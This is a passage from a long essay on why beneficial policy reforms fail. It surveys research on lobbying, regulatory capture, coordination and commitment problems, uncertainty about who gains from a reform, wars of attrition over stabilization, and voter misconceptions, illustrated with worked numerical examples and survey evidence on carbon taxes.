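The tight-knit groups that worried Weyl resemble the special interests of ordinary politics. The usual explanation for the power of special interests comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. He argued that self-interested people in a large group will free ride instead, because one person's contribution is too small to affect the result.

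Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $20 each and gives 1,000 firms $1 million each. The consumers lose $2 billion and the firms gain $1 billion, so society is $1 billion worse off. Yet no consumer would spend more than $20 to fight the rule, even if she were certain to win.

The firms can free ride too. Suppose a $1 million campaign by either side shifts the rule's chance of survival by one percentage point in that side's favor. The campaign is worth $10 million to the firms together but only $10,000 to each, so no firm would pay for it alone. They need an association that collects $1,000 from each of them. The same campaign would be worth $20 million to the consumers and would cost them a cent each, but collecting a cent from each of 100 million people would cost far more than the amount collected. If only five firms shared the $1 billion, the campaign would be worth $2 million to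 each, and any of them would gain even if it paid the full cost.

Olson thought many industries were small enough to organize easily. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers had no comparable lobby.

Large groups can organize if they offer members something that outsiders cannot get. American farmers who joined the Farm Bureau got priority help from advisers whose salaries the government helped to pay, and membership reached 466,000 in 1921. By 1933 it had fallen to 163,000, although the bureau had meanwhile helped to pass laws that farmers liked. Olson attributed the drop to a new agreement that limited the special help advisers could give to members. Hard times may also have left farmers less able to afford the dues.

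Olson observed that single industries often obtained tariffs and tax loopholes, but that business as a whole, which is a large group, had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. He also accepted that voting takes so little effort that people often do it without weighing whether it is worthwhile. His theory therefore works better for obscure rules than for reforms that voters would notice. Millions of homeowners would lose a large part of their wealth under the COST, and they could vote against it without any lobby to organize them.

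### Industries that want regulation

George Stigler took from Olson the idea that producers organize better than consumers, according to ProMarket (2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. Voters have little reason to study each policy, and they must choose one representative to handle every policy. Stigler thought no candidate could win by uniting the opponents of oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards, because most of those opponents care very little about each issue.

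Stigler explained why an industry might prefer regulation to cash. By his figures, limits on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion a year, while a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry as the limits were. But new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share of the subsidy. Controls on entry avoid that problem, and Stigler noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

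Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were trying to hold back a new competitor. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances that trucks could not yet manage well, and where roads were good. The limits broadly followed this pattern. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a government trying to protect weak roads from damage would also set looser limits where roads were good. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave results that he called "not robust".

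A later assessment in ProMarket concluded that Stigler had claimed too much. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, defends a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that safety tests for new drugs may protect patients and still favor large companies, which can afford them more easily than small ones. A company's gain from a rule is therefore weak evidence that the company got it adopted.

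Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, thought competition between lobbies would limit the damage, because a more wasteful policy gives its victims more reason to fight back. Gerber and Patashnik (2006), in *Government Performance*, reply that inefficient policies such as farm subsidies can last a very long time.

### Owners who paid for their privilege

Gordon Tullock showed in 1975 that people may defend a privilege fiercely even when they earn nothing extra from it. In the earlier example, a cap on taxi licenses raises a driver's earnings by $100 a day, or $25,000 over a year of 250 working days. If investors want a 5% return, a license sells for $500,000. The first owner, who got the license free, keeps the whole gain when he sells it. The buyer earns only a normal return on her money, but she loses $500,000 if the city removes the cap.

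Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Holcombe (2019) explains in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* that the policy stays inefficient even though the current owners do no better than other investors.

Phasing out a privilege slowly does not solve the problem. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, asked who would buy a New York license that was certain to lose its value. Dublin gave established operators new licenses that they could sell to new drivers, which reduced their loss but did not eliminate it. Full compensation is another option, but it has its own difficulties.

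Kay's claim that the harm from restrictive licensing was irreversible proved too pessimistic. The political resistance of New York's taxi license owners had protected them from reform, but ride-hailing companies later entered the city without buying licenses, and the price of a license collapsed.

### Contributions weighed against public welfare

Stigler did not specify how much harm a government would accept in return for an industry's support. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman supplied a model of this in 1994. The government in their model wants to maximize

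*C* + *aW*,

where *C* is the money it receives from organized groups, *W* is public welfare in dollars, and *a* is the weight it puts on welfare. Each group states how much it will give for each possible policy, and the government then chooses.

Suppose the government can apply the rule from the first example at any strength *s* between 0 and 1. The firms gain $1 billion times *s*. Society's net loss is $1 billion times *s*², since a mild version does little damage. If nobody organizes the consumers, the firms need to pay the government only *a* times the net loss. Their gain after this payment is $1 billion times (*s* − *as*²), which is largest when *s* = 1/(2*a*).

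| Weight on welfare (*a*) | Strength of the rule | Firms' gain | Society's net loss | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| 10 | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 100 | 0.5% | $5 million | $25,000 | $2.5 million |

A government grants weaker favors when it cares more about welfare, but it never refuses them altogether. The firms pay half of their gain in every row.

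Two studies of American trade barriers, by Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi in 1999 and by Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay in 2000, estimated the model. Both found that organized industries received protection roughly as the model predicts, but that the government gave far more weight to public welfare than to contributions. This counts against the obstruction claim, because a government that gives public welfare so much weight should reject most of the harmful policies that lobbies want. The model also predicts that contributions will be large compared with the favors they buy, but real contributions are much smaller than it predicts.

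### Why so little money enters politics

In 1972 Tullock noticed how little was spent on American campaigns, about $200 million, when the government controlled spending and regulations worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) returned to his puzzle with newer figures in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defense contractors and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of defense goods and services. The sugar industry gave $192,000 in 1985. By one estimate, these contributions saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar given.

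If contributions earned such returns, many more companies would make them. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the type of fund companies and unions use to give to candidates. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC money changes votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes in the opposite direction from what donors wanted. They also ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, scoring members by how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. When they tracked the same members over time, changes in contributions made no detectable difference to the scores. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved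 the score by 30 to 40 points out of 100.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) concluded that most campaign giving resembles charity. Of the roughly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, about $2.4 billion came from 21 million individuals, who gave $115 on average. Because politicians can raise money from so many people, no single industry has much leverage over them.

This is good evidence that campaign money doesn't buy floor votes in Congress, but weaker evidence against the influence of lobbying in general. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997 and 1998, and lobbying may influence what a bill contains or whether it gets a vote.

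### How a tiny effect can pay

Karam Kang, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied lobbying by tracking 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 (*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, 2015). She followed policies instead of whole bills because Congress often moves a policy from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar power, for instance, failed in an energy bill and then passed in the bank bailout.

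Lobbying reports give a company's total spending but do not break it down by policy. Kang therefore grouped the main energy companies and associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and assumed that each would spend on a policy until one more dollar brought back only a dollar of expected benefit. She estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.054 percentage points but still earned the coalitions a net return of 137% to 152%.

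Both results can be true because the policies were worth so much. Suppose a policy is worth $500 million to an industry, and $200,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $500,000, so the industry nets $300,000, or 150% of what it spent. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, estimated that the policies were worth over $400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying. The spending was 0.04% of the value, so it would have paid for itself by shifting the chance of passage by an average of 0.04 percentage points in the companies' favor.

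Diminishing returns may also help to explain Tullock's puzzle. In the most favorable case for an opponent, Kang's model gives these reductions in a policy's chance of passing:

| Spending against a policy | Reduction in its chance of passing |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.12 percentage points |
| $66,000 | 0.40 percentage points |
| $3 million | 1.19 percentage points |

The first dollars a company spends on lobbying produce most of the return, so it can earn a high average return and still have no reason to spend more. The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

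Supporters got much less for their money. In their most favorable case, $3 million raised a policy's chance by only 0.05 points. This fits the idea that lobbying protects existing policy, although the difference disappeared when Kang used another version of her model. She also cites a study of 98 policy issues between 1999 and 2002, in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying generally had little effect but that defenders of existing policy had several advantages. Opponents can stop a proposal by winning at any one committee or vote, and they can always warn of unknown consequences.

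Kang's figures are strong evidence against lobbying as the main reason these policies failed. Congress rejected or ignored 493 of the 538. The coalitions lobbied on 460, and at 0.054 percentage points per policy, their spending would be expected to change about 0.25 outcomes in total. At the top of her margin of error, it would change about two.

But Kang's method covers only policies that someone has introduced in Congress. She warns that lobbies may keep other ideas from getting that far, so a ban on lobbying could change more than her estimates suggest. Defenders of the obstruction claim can reasonably say that most blocking happens before a policy is introduced. To support this, they need records of legislators dropping plans under pressure, because voting and spending data will not show it.

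Rode and Kyle Meng found a much larger effect when they studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by about 13 percentage points. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Rode and Meng used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass, to see how each company's share price moved with the bill's chances. From this they worked out what each company stood to gain or lose, and they compared that with its spending on the bill. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by companies that expected losses was more effective than lobbying by those that expected gains.

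That is roughly thirty times the largest effect Kang found for any energy policy. The two studies use different models, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. But the gap is plausible, because Waxman-Markey passed the House and had a real chance of becoming law, while most of Kang's policies never got out of committee, whether or not they faced opposition. Lobbying probably matters most when a major reform is already close to passing.

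Investors also seem to think lobbying pays. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* examined a US law that restricted lobbyists. Shares in companies that lobbied heavily fell by 0.7% relative to expectations over three days, and by 1.4% over 21 days. *The Market for Political Influence* cites evidence that former officials earn a premium as lobbyists, which disappears when the politicians they know leave office. This suggests clients pay for access as well as expertise. But the same paper says economists still lack credible estimates of what political influence costs the economy. A company can profit by winning a contract that an equally good rival would otherwise have won, at little cost to anyone but the rival.

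### Winston's doubts

Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thinks the evidence for interest-group explanations is weak. In an article that Jayakumar excerpts in *Good Enough for Government Work?*, he says economists have spent centuries cataloguing market failures but have written little in-depth analysis of why government inefficiency lasts. His criticism covers explanations based on the people who supply policy, such as officials and elected politicians, as well as those based on lobbies. He argues that if nobody knows why bad policies persist, it is very hard to say how governments could improve them.

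Gerber and Patashnik cite Winston's own work on transportation among studies showing that interest groups cause serious distortions, so he is not saying that lobbies are harmless. But it is hard to get from particular cases to a general explanation. Much of the older evidence, including Stigler's, consists of showing that a policy benefits a group and inferring that the group caused it. This inference can explain almost any policy after the fact, since nearly every policy benefits somebody. A stronger test would be whether a theory can predict which reforms will fail. Olson's theory does not do this reliably, because some well-organized industries lose.

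### Reforms that bring no credit

A good policy can also fail without any lobby opposing it. Gerber and Patashnik assume that politicians mainly want to win elections, so a politician will support a reform only if it helps her politically more than it hurts her, however much it would help the public. They use the term "zero credit" for policies that would do a lot of good but offer no political reward that a politician could keep for herself.

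The reward is hard to keep because a politician cannot patent a policy to stop rivals from copying it. Suppose a senator campaigns for a charge on driving at busy times and loses two points in the polls while she explains it. If she fails, she has lost those points for nothing. Even if she succeeds and the charge becomes popular, her opponent can adopt it too. Voters who like the charge then have no reason to prefer her, and she may still be two points behind.

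In Gerber and Patashnik's own example, a study had shown that a common operation worked no better than a sham one, but they expected little political effort to improve the evidence behind surgery. A politician who took up the cause would have to challenge patients' trust in their doctors, and if she won the public over, everyone else in Congress would support it too. Patashnik later applied the argument to congestion charges in The Monkey Cage's *Why Government Fails to Adopt Painless Solutions to the Nation’s Problems*, where he said lobbyists and ideologues at best partly explained the lack of action.

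This supports the obstruction claim only if the claim covers collective action problems in general. Persuading the public is such a problem for politicians, because each would rather let someone else take the risk. But Patri Friedman blamed concentrated interests, and this problem can arise without them. Stricter limits on lobbying would not help, but better-informed voters might, because the senator would have less to explain.

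The theory is also hard to test, since a politician who stays silent may doubt that the reform would work. Its best support comes from a reform that did find sponsors, the deregulation of the airlines. In 1978 Congress ended the controls on entry that Stigler had used as an example seven years earlier. The major airlines were well organized and strongly opposed the change, while the millions of passengers who stood to gain were mostly unorganized. But Senator Ted Kennedy saw a chance to improve his standing with the growing consumer movement, and Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the airline regulator, also pushed for deregulation.

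## Bargains that fail although most people would gain

Besides lobbying, Patri Friedman blamed failed collective action, in which people who would gain from a reform cannot reach or keep an agreement to adopt it. Writers often call any such failure a "coordination problem", but the phrase covers three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

### Three meanings of "coordination problem"

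In a pure coordination game, each player wants to do what the others do. Suppose two railway companies use an old track width. Both would earn more with a wider one, but only if their trains can still run on each other's lines. In each cell below, the first number is company A's profit and the second is company B's.

| | B keeps the old width | B changes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old width** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
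| **A changes** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither company will change alone, but each will change if it expects the other to. They only need to agree on a date. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967. Once everybody else had switched, no driver had any reason to stay on the left.

A prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve because each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose steelmakers and carmakers can each lobby for a tariff. A tariff is worth 1 to the industry that gets it and costs the other 3.

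| | Carmakers hold back | Carmakers lobby |
|---|---|---|
| **Steelmakers hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Steelmakers lobby** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both industries would be better off if neither lobbied, but agreeing on a date to stop wouldn't help, because each would still gain by lobbying. They need a penalty, such as a fine of 2 for lobbying. An industry that lobbied alone would then end up with 2, less than the 3 it would get if neither lobbied, so both would hold back. The threat of retaliation can also work if the two industries expect to deal with each other for years. Olson's free riders face the same problem in a much larger group.

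In a commitment problem, one side has to act first and trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose a reform would raise a country's income from 6 to 10 but also shift power from its rulers to their rivals. The rivals promise to share the 10 equally.

| | Rivals keep the promise | Rivals break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers allow the reform** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Rulers block the reform** | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

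Once they have power, the rivals do better by breaking the promise. The rulers foresee this and block the reform, although both sides would prefer the equal split. The remedy has to bind the rivals later, for instance through a court they cannot overrule. Alternatively, the rivals could pay the rulers 4 in advance, if they can raise the money and trust the rulers to go ahead with the reform.

### Why winners do not buy out losers

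Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost and make binding contracts, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights at the start. If this applied to politics, harmful policies should not last. In the earlier example, a rule costs consumers $2 billion and gives firms $1 billion. Consumers could pay the firms $1.5 billion to give it up, and both sides would be $500 million better off.

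Economists often judge reforms by the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a reform passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test does not require the winners to pay, and there are several reasons why they might not.

One obstacle is that the 100 million consumers would each have to contribute $15, and each could free ride on the others. A government can solve this by collecting the money in tax, but taxes discourage some useful work and investment. Suppose a reform is worth 120 to the winners and costs the losers 100. If raising 1 in tax costs taxpayers 1.25, full compensation costs 125, more than the winners gain. The losers also have a reason to exaggerate their losses, just as landowners hold out for inflated prices.

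The economist Daron Acemoglu gave a deeper reason in his 2003 article "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" Private contracts work because the state enforces them, but no higher authority can enforce the promises of those who control the state. If rulers accept money for a better policy and stay in power, they can bring back the old policy later. If they give up power in return for a pension, the new rulers can stop paying it. Because whoever holds power later can break the deal, both sides may turn down a bargain that would make them richer.

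This theory and the lobbying account differ on reforms that would raise the income of the people blocking them. A lobby that cares only about money should welcome such a reform. Rulers who expect to lose power may still refuse it, because they could not protect their share afterward. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Francis I of Austria turned down a railway because he feared it would bring revolution. His reason fits the theory, but we can't tell from the story whether a credible promise would have changed his mind.

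The theory also implies that compensation should work better when losers receive it immediately or when the reform itself provides it, as China's dual-track prices did.

### When nobody knows who will win

Compensation is also difficult when nobody can tell who the losers will be. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) showed that this uncertainty can defeat a reform that most people would gain from, even when no lobby opposes it and everyone understands the policy.

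Suppose a country of 100 voters is deciding whether to cut tariffs. Forty voters work in export industries and are sure to gain 1 each. The other sixty work in protected industries. Twenty of them will move to better jobs and gain 1, while forty will lose 1, but none of the sixty knows which group they will be in. Each of them therefore expects

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes against the reform, which loses by 60 to 40. If a government imposed it anyway, sixty people would find that they had gained and forty that they had lost. The reform would then survive a vote by 60 to 40, with a total gain of 20.

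Every voter in this example knows that the reform would benefit a majority and raise total income, and none is especially afraid of risk. The sixty lack information about themselves, which a publicity campaign could not supply. In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, workers have to pay for training before they learn how much changing industries will cost them.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. Suppose ten voters are sure to gain 9 each. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 9 and seventy will lose 2, but none of them knows which group they will be in, so each expects to gain about 0.44. All 100 vote for the reform. Once the seventy losers know how it has affected them, they can repeal it, even though the total gain is 130.

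Fernandez and Rodrik argued that voters are more likely to correct the mistake of adopting a harmful reform than the mistake of rejecting a beneficial one. Voters who adopt a reform find out how it affects them and can reverse it, but those who reject it never learn whether they would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. If people expect a reform to be short-lived, they may also refuse to pay for retraining and vote against the reform from the start.

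In the tariff example, compensation would win enough votes only if voters trusted that it would be paid. If each of the sixty eventual winners paid 0.8, the forty losers would receive 1.2 each and everybody would end up 0.2 better off, so all 100 voters should support the package. But the winners cannot commit to these payments, because after the reform they would have a majority of 60 to 40 and could vote to cancel them. If the sixty voters who don't know whether they will win foresee this, they again expect to lose 1/3 each and vote no.

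Fernandez and Rodrik noted that their result holds only if voters have no costless way to make the decision reflect how strongly they feel. Quadratic voting is meant to provide one. If people pay with money and agree on the chance that a vote will change the outcome, each sure winner buys three times as many votes as each uncertain voter, so the reform passes by two to one. If they instead use voice credits that expire, and nothing else is on the ballot, everyone would spend their whole budget and the reform would again lose by 60 to 40.

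### Evidence from trade reforms and the laboratory

Fernandez and Rodrik offered their model to explain the trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case an authoritarian government opened the country to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. This reversal is hard to explain by lobbying alone, because companies that stood to gain should have lobbied for the reform from the start.

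The pattern is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Some opponents may have gone bankrupt, leaving the companies that had done well to speak for business. Others may have misjudged the policy. Rodrik (2013) later pointed out in *When Ideas Trump Interests* that many reforms benefit the elites who once blocked them, and argued from this that interests depend on people's ideas about how the world works. If business leaders were wrong about the policy, better evidence might have persuaded them beforehand, whereas in the 1991 model it could not have, because their expectations were correct on average.

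In a 2004 comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the economist Antonio Ciccone objected to the theory itself, showing that uncertainty in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model can produce a lasting reform that fully informed voters would have rejected. Suppose a worker could earn $3,000 more by changing industries, but would have to spend $2,000 on training and $2,000 on moving. If she knew both costs in advance, she would stay where she was and might oppose the reform. If she paid for the training before learning the cost of moving, she would still move, because spending another $2,000 would bring her $3,000. She would then have a reason to vote to keep the reform.

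Uncertainty can also protect people from harmful reforms. Suppose a reform would give sixty voters 1 each and take 2 from each of the other forty, for a net loss of 20. If everyone knows which group they are in, it passes by 60 to 40. If nobody knows, each voter expects to lose 0.2 and all reject it. Ciccone built a different model in which uncertainty does favor existing policy, as Fernandez and Rodrik had claimed. The bias they described is therefore possible, but it does not follow from uncertainty alone.

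Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui added a cost of taking part in politics, which gave people a reason to free ride on others on their own side. They report that uncertainty still made reform less common.

Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, found no such bias in the decisions of groups. Each group had five people, who started with 240 points each. In the version closest to the tariff example, a reform would raise two known winners to 366 points. One of the other three would also rise to 366 and two would fall to 171, but none of the three knew which of them would gain. Each of the three therefore stood to lose 4 points on average, while the group would gain 240 in total. Purely selfish voters should have rejected the reform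 by three to two.

Groups in the experiment passed many more reforms than they would have if everyone had voted selfishly, and random mistakes could not explain the whole difference. Some people who expected to lose voted yes because they valued the larger total, although some who expected to gain voted no because they disliked the inequality. But those who expected to lose had little money at stake, since an expected loss of 4 points was worth only €0.16. Workers who might lose their jobs would probably be less willing to vote for the common good. Paetzel and colleagues also found that people were more likely to reject a reform that would hurt them if they thought their vote would be decisive.

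### Waiting for the other side to pay

A country can delay a policy change for years even when everyone agrees that it is necessary and roughly what the new policy must be. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) examined governments that had let deficits and inflation grow although they would clearly have to stop them eventually. They explained the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side endures a damaging situation in the hope that the other will give in first.

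Suppose ending the inflation requires 100 in new taxes, and two groups can each veto a plan. The group that gives in first pays 75 and the other pays 25, so a group saves 50 by outlasting its rival. Each month of delay costs one group 2 and the other 5. Each group knows its own cost but not its rival's.

The first group gains by waiting another month if it thinks its rival has more than a 4% chance of giving in during that month, because 4% of 50 is 2. The second group needs a chance of more than 10%. As the months pass, each side learns that its rival is not among the weakest opponents it might have faced. Eventually the group with the higher cost decides waiting is no longer worthwhile and accepts the larger bill. If that takes eight months, the delay costs the two groups 56 in total, more than the 50 they were fighting over.

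The delay would end at once if the groups had to split the taxes equally, because neither could gain by waiting. It would also end if they knew each other's costs, because the weaker one would see that it was going to lose and would give in. The model also predicts longer delays when the split is more unequal, or when a country makes inflation easier to live with, for example by automatically raising wages in line with prices. A sudden crisis can bring the reform forward by making delay more painful.

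It follows that a government may adopt a plan it once rejected, even though neither the plan nor the balance of power has changed. Alesina and Drazen pointed out that Raymond Poincaré's successful 1926 program in France closely resembled his failed program of 1924. Germany's successful program of November 1923 followed several similar ones that had failed, and Israel's program of July 1985 included many measures that its government had previously rejected. Someone explaining these cases by lobbying would normally look for a change in the opponents' strength.

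These cases do not clearly distinguish between the two explanations, because power had often shifted too. The French right had consolidated its position by 1926, and workers bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Alesina and Drazen also used these episodes to motivate their model, so the episodes are not an independent test of it.

*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested the theory on a large sample of rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. It counted a deficit above 4.75% of national income, or inflation above about 14%, as a crisis. In the year after a deficit crisis, countries with a directly elected president cut the deficit by about 3.4% of national income, compared with 1.5% in other countries. Governments also cut more when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature, and stabilizations were more likely just after an election.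 International Monetary Fund programs had at best a weak effect.

The link between crises and reform is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually large deficit will often shrink the next year anyway. The difference between types of government is more informative. It fits the war of attrition model, in which a side that cannot block a plan has little reason to keep fighting. But the lobbying account predicts the same difference, because lobbies have fewer places to stop a bill when the executive is strong.

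The war of attrition model predicts that the passage of time alone makes reform more likely, which provides a better test. According to Alesina and colleagues, Hamann and Prati looked for this effect in countries with inflation above 40% a year and did not find it. Alesina and colleagues agreed with them that automatic wage and price increases might have prolonged the contest. Even if they did, the model's most distinctive prediction still lacks good statistical support.

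Giving executives more power by removing vetoes may speed up reforms that have stalled over who will pay, but it may also make it harder to strike bargains that depend on trust. An executive strong enough to end a war of attrition can also make the losers pay most of the cost, and can more easily cancel any compensation it promised them. Voters may still be tempted to give executives this power. In *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2020) asked people in a laboratory to choose between decision rules with and without checks on the executive, and found that they were more willing to weaken the checks when gridlock was blocking a reform.

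## What voters and officials do not know, and what offices fail to use

A broken promise or a long standoff can block a reform that everyone understands. But many reforms may fail for the simpler reason that voters misjudge their effects or officials have never seen the evidence.

### Whether voters' mistakes cancel out

An electorate can know very little and still choose well if its mistakes are random. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two policies, and only 100 of them know which is better. If the other 900 guess, about 450 pick each policy, and the informed votes make the better one win by about 550 to 450. But if 60% of the uninformed vote for the worse policy, it wins by 540 to 460.

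The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that the public's errors about economics lean in consistent directions. His main evidence came from a 1996 survey in which pollsters asked ordinary Americans and economists the same questions. He found four biases: the public underrates markets, underrates dealings with foreigners, values jobs above what the jobs produce, and thinks the economy is doing worse than it is. He thought such errors last because a voter loses almost nothing by believing what she finds comforting. If a tariff would cost her $500 a year and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes, voting for it costs her a twentieth of a cent a year on average.

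Donald Wittman, another economist, had defended the opposite view in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), and the two later debated it in print. Wittman held that electoral competition punishes error much as market competition does. If most voters are wrong about an expensive policy, a candidate can win by telling them so. Voters don't have to study the subject, because they can follow people they trust and discount what lobbies say.

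Wittman's argument works best for voters who want to be right. The voters Caplan describes would rather keep their beliefs, so a candidate who corrects them loses to one who agrees with them, and competition produces the policy they mistakenly favor. Even a candidate who changes voters' minds may get no lasting credit.

Robin Hanson, Caplan's colleague, puts even more weight on public opinion. In *The Big Public Failures*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the economic theory of politics explains some inefficiency, but far less than he sees. He thought Caplan's four biases also explained too little, and preferred Caplan's later suggestion that governments do bad things that sound good, while markets do good things that sound bad. Hanson's list of twenty large policy errors in the United States includes free use of crowded roads, where he thinks the best charges would raise about $200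 billion a year, and licensing rules that cover about 22% of workers.

Some of the neglected ideas on the list hardly depend on government. Almost nobody pays to have their brain preserved after death, though Hanson thinks it would be a bargain. He included such cases because he considers voters' opinions, rather than government itself, to be the core problem. If people ignore a good idea that needs no new law, lobbying cannot be the reason. But the argument depends on his estimates, and plenty of informed people would reject the one about brains. Licensing also has obvious beneficiaries who lobby for it. A reader pointed out under the post that the list leaves out policies that both sound good and are good, so it cannot show that the two qualities usually conflict.

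Hanson also asked why scholars who can see that a policy is wasteful cannot explain this to voters. Several teams of economists have tried in surveys, explaining a policy to randomly chosen respondents and comparing their views with the other respondents'.

### Explaining a carbon tax

Many economists favor taxing carbon emissions and returning the money in equal payments. The payments can leave most poor households better off, though two French researchers concede in a VoxEU column that this is not intuitive. Suppose a poor household spends €1,000 a year on fuel and a rich one spends €2,500. If neither cuts back, a 10% tax takes €100 from the first and €250 from the second. Each then receives €175, so the poor household gains €75 and the rich one loses €75, even though fuel takes a larger share of the poor household's income.

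*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, conducted in 2021 and 2022. Some respondents watched a video of two to three minutes about the damage climate change would do in their own country. Others watched a five-minute video about how three policies work, including their drawbacks. A third group watched both, and the rest watched neither. In the rich countries, 37% of those who saw no video supported a carbon tax with cash transfers.

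The policy video raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. The average increase was 27% of the starting level, so support that started at 40% would rise by about 11 percentage points. The video about climate damage made people more willing to donate money and sign a petition, but it barely changed their views on policy. *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), the version in the American Economic Review, reports the same difference.

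This is good evidence that ignorance of how a policy works reduces support for it. The share of people who thought the poor would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30% to 47% after the policy video. Ignorance of the problem mattered much less. Most respondents were already worried about the climate, and what they knew about its causes hardly predicted which policies they supported.

A survey in France was less encouraging. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, questioned 3,002 people in February and March 2019, during the protests that had begun against the country's carbon tax. They asked about a plan to raise the tax by €50 a tonne and pay every adult €110 a year. Only 10% approved and 70% disapproved. The researchers calculated that 70% of households would gain financially, but only 14% of respondents expected to.

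Douenne and Fabre used each respondent's answers about heating and driving to estimate whether their household would win or lose. They told the respondent the result and said that such estimates were right five times out of six. Of the people who had wrongly expected to lose, only 12% changed their minds. Respondents gave the estimate more weight when it was bad news, and supporters of the protests were especially likely to dismiss good news.

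Beliefs still strongly affected approval among people who changed them. Douenne and Fabre could estimate this effect because they randomized both the information people received and the income limit for a version of the payment restricted to poorer people. Becoming convinced that one's household would not lose raised the chance of approving by about 40 percentage points. Coming to believe that the tax would help the environment had about the same effect, and believing that it would favor the poor added 27 points. They calculated that approval could reach 90% if everyone held correct beliefs, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the few people whom the information persuaded.

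The two surveys can be reconciled, because people given a five-minute explanation have a reason to believe the answer, while those given a one-line estimate have to take it on trust. The French respondents also answered in the middle of a national fight over the tax. Two to three years later, the policy video raised support in France too. But neither survey included a reply from an organized opponent. Douenne and Fabre note that 48% of French people had accepted a higher carbon tax before the protests, so a public campaign can undo far more support than a video creates.

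### Ignorance, fairness and distrust

A person who opposes a carbon tax because she thinks it will cost her money may misunderstand the tax, or she may understand it and distrust the government. Suppose a couple would pay €160 a year more for fuel and receive €220 in rebates, a gain of €60. If they think there is a 30% chance that the government will stop paying the rebate and keep the tax, they expect to get only €154 back and lose €6. Learning more economics would not change that calculation. They face the same commitment problem that stops winners from buying out losers. French voters had some reason for suspicion, because most of the growing revenue from the actual tax had gone into the state budget.

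Douenne and Fabre told respondents that the government was studying their proposal, so that any distrust would show up in the answers. In their draft, they explained the resistance mainly by motivated reasoning, in which people who dislike a tax adjust their beliefs to fit. In the published version, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), they are more cautious and say the pattern also fits distrust or uncertainty. Distrust and uncertainty differ from ignorance because both can persist after an accurate explanation.

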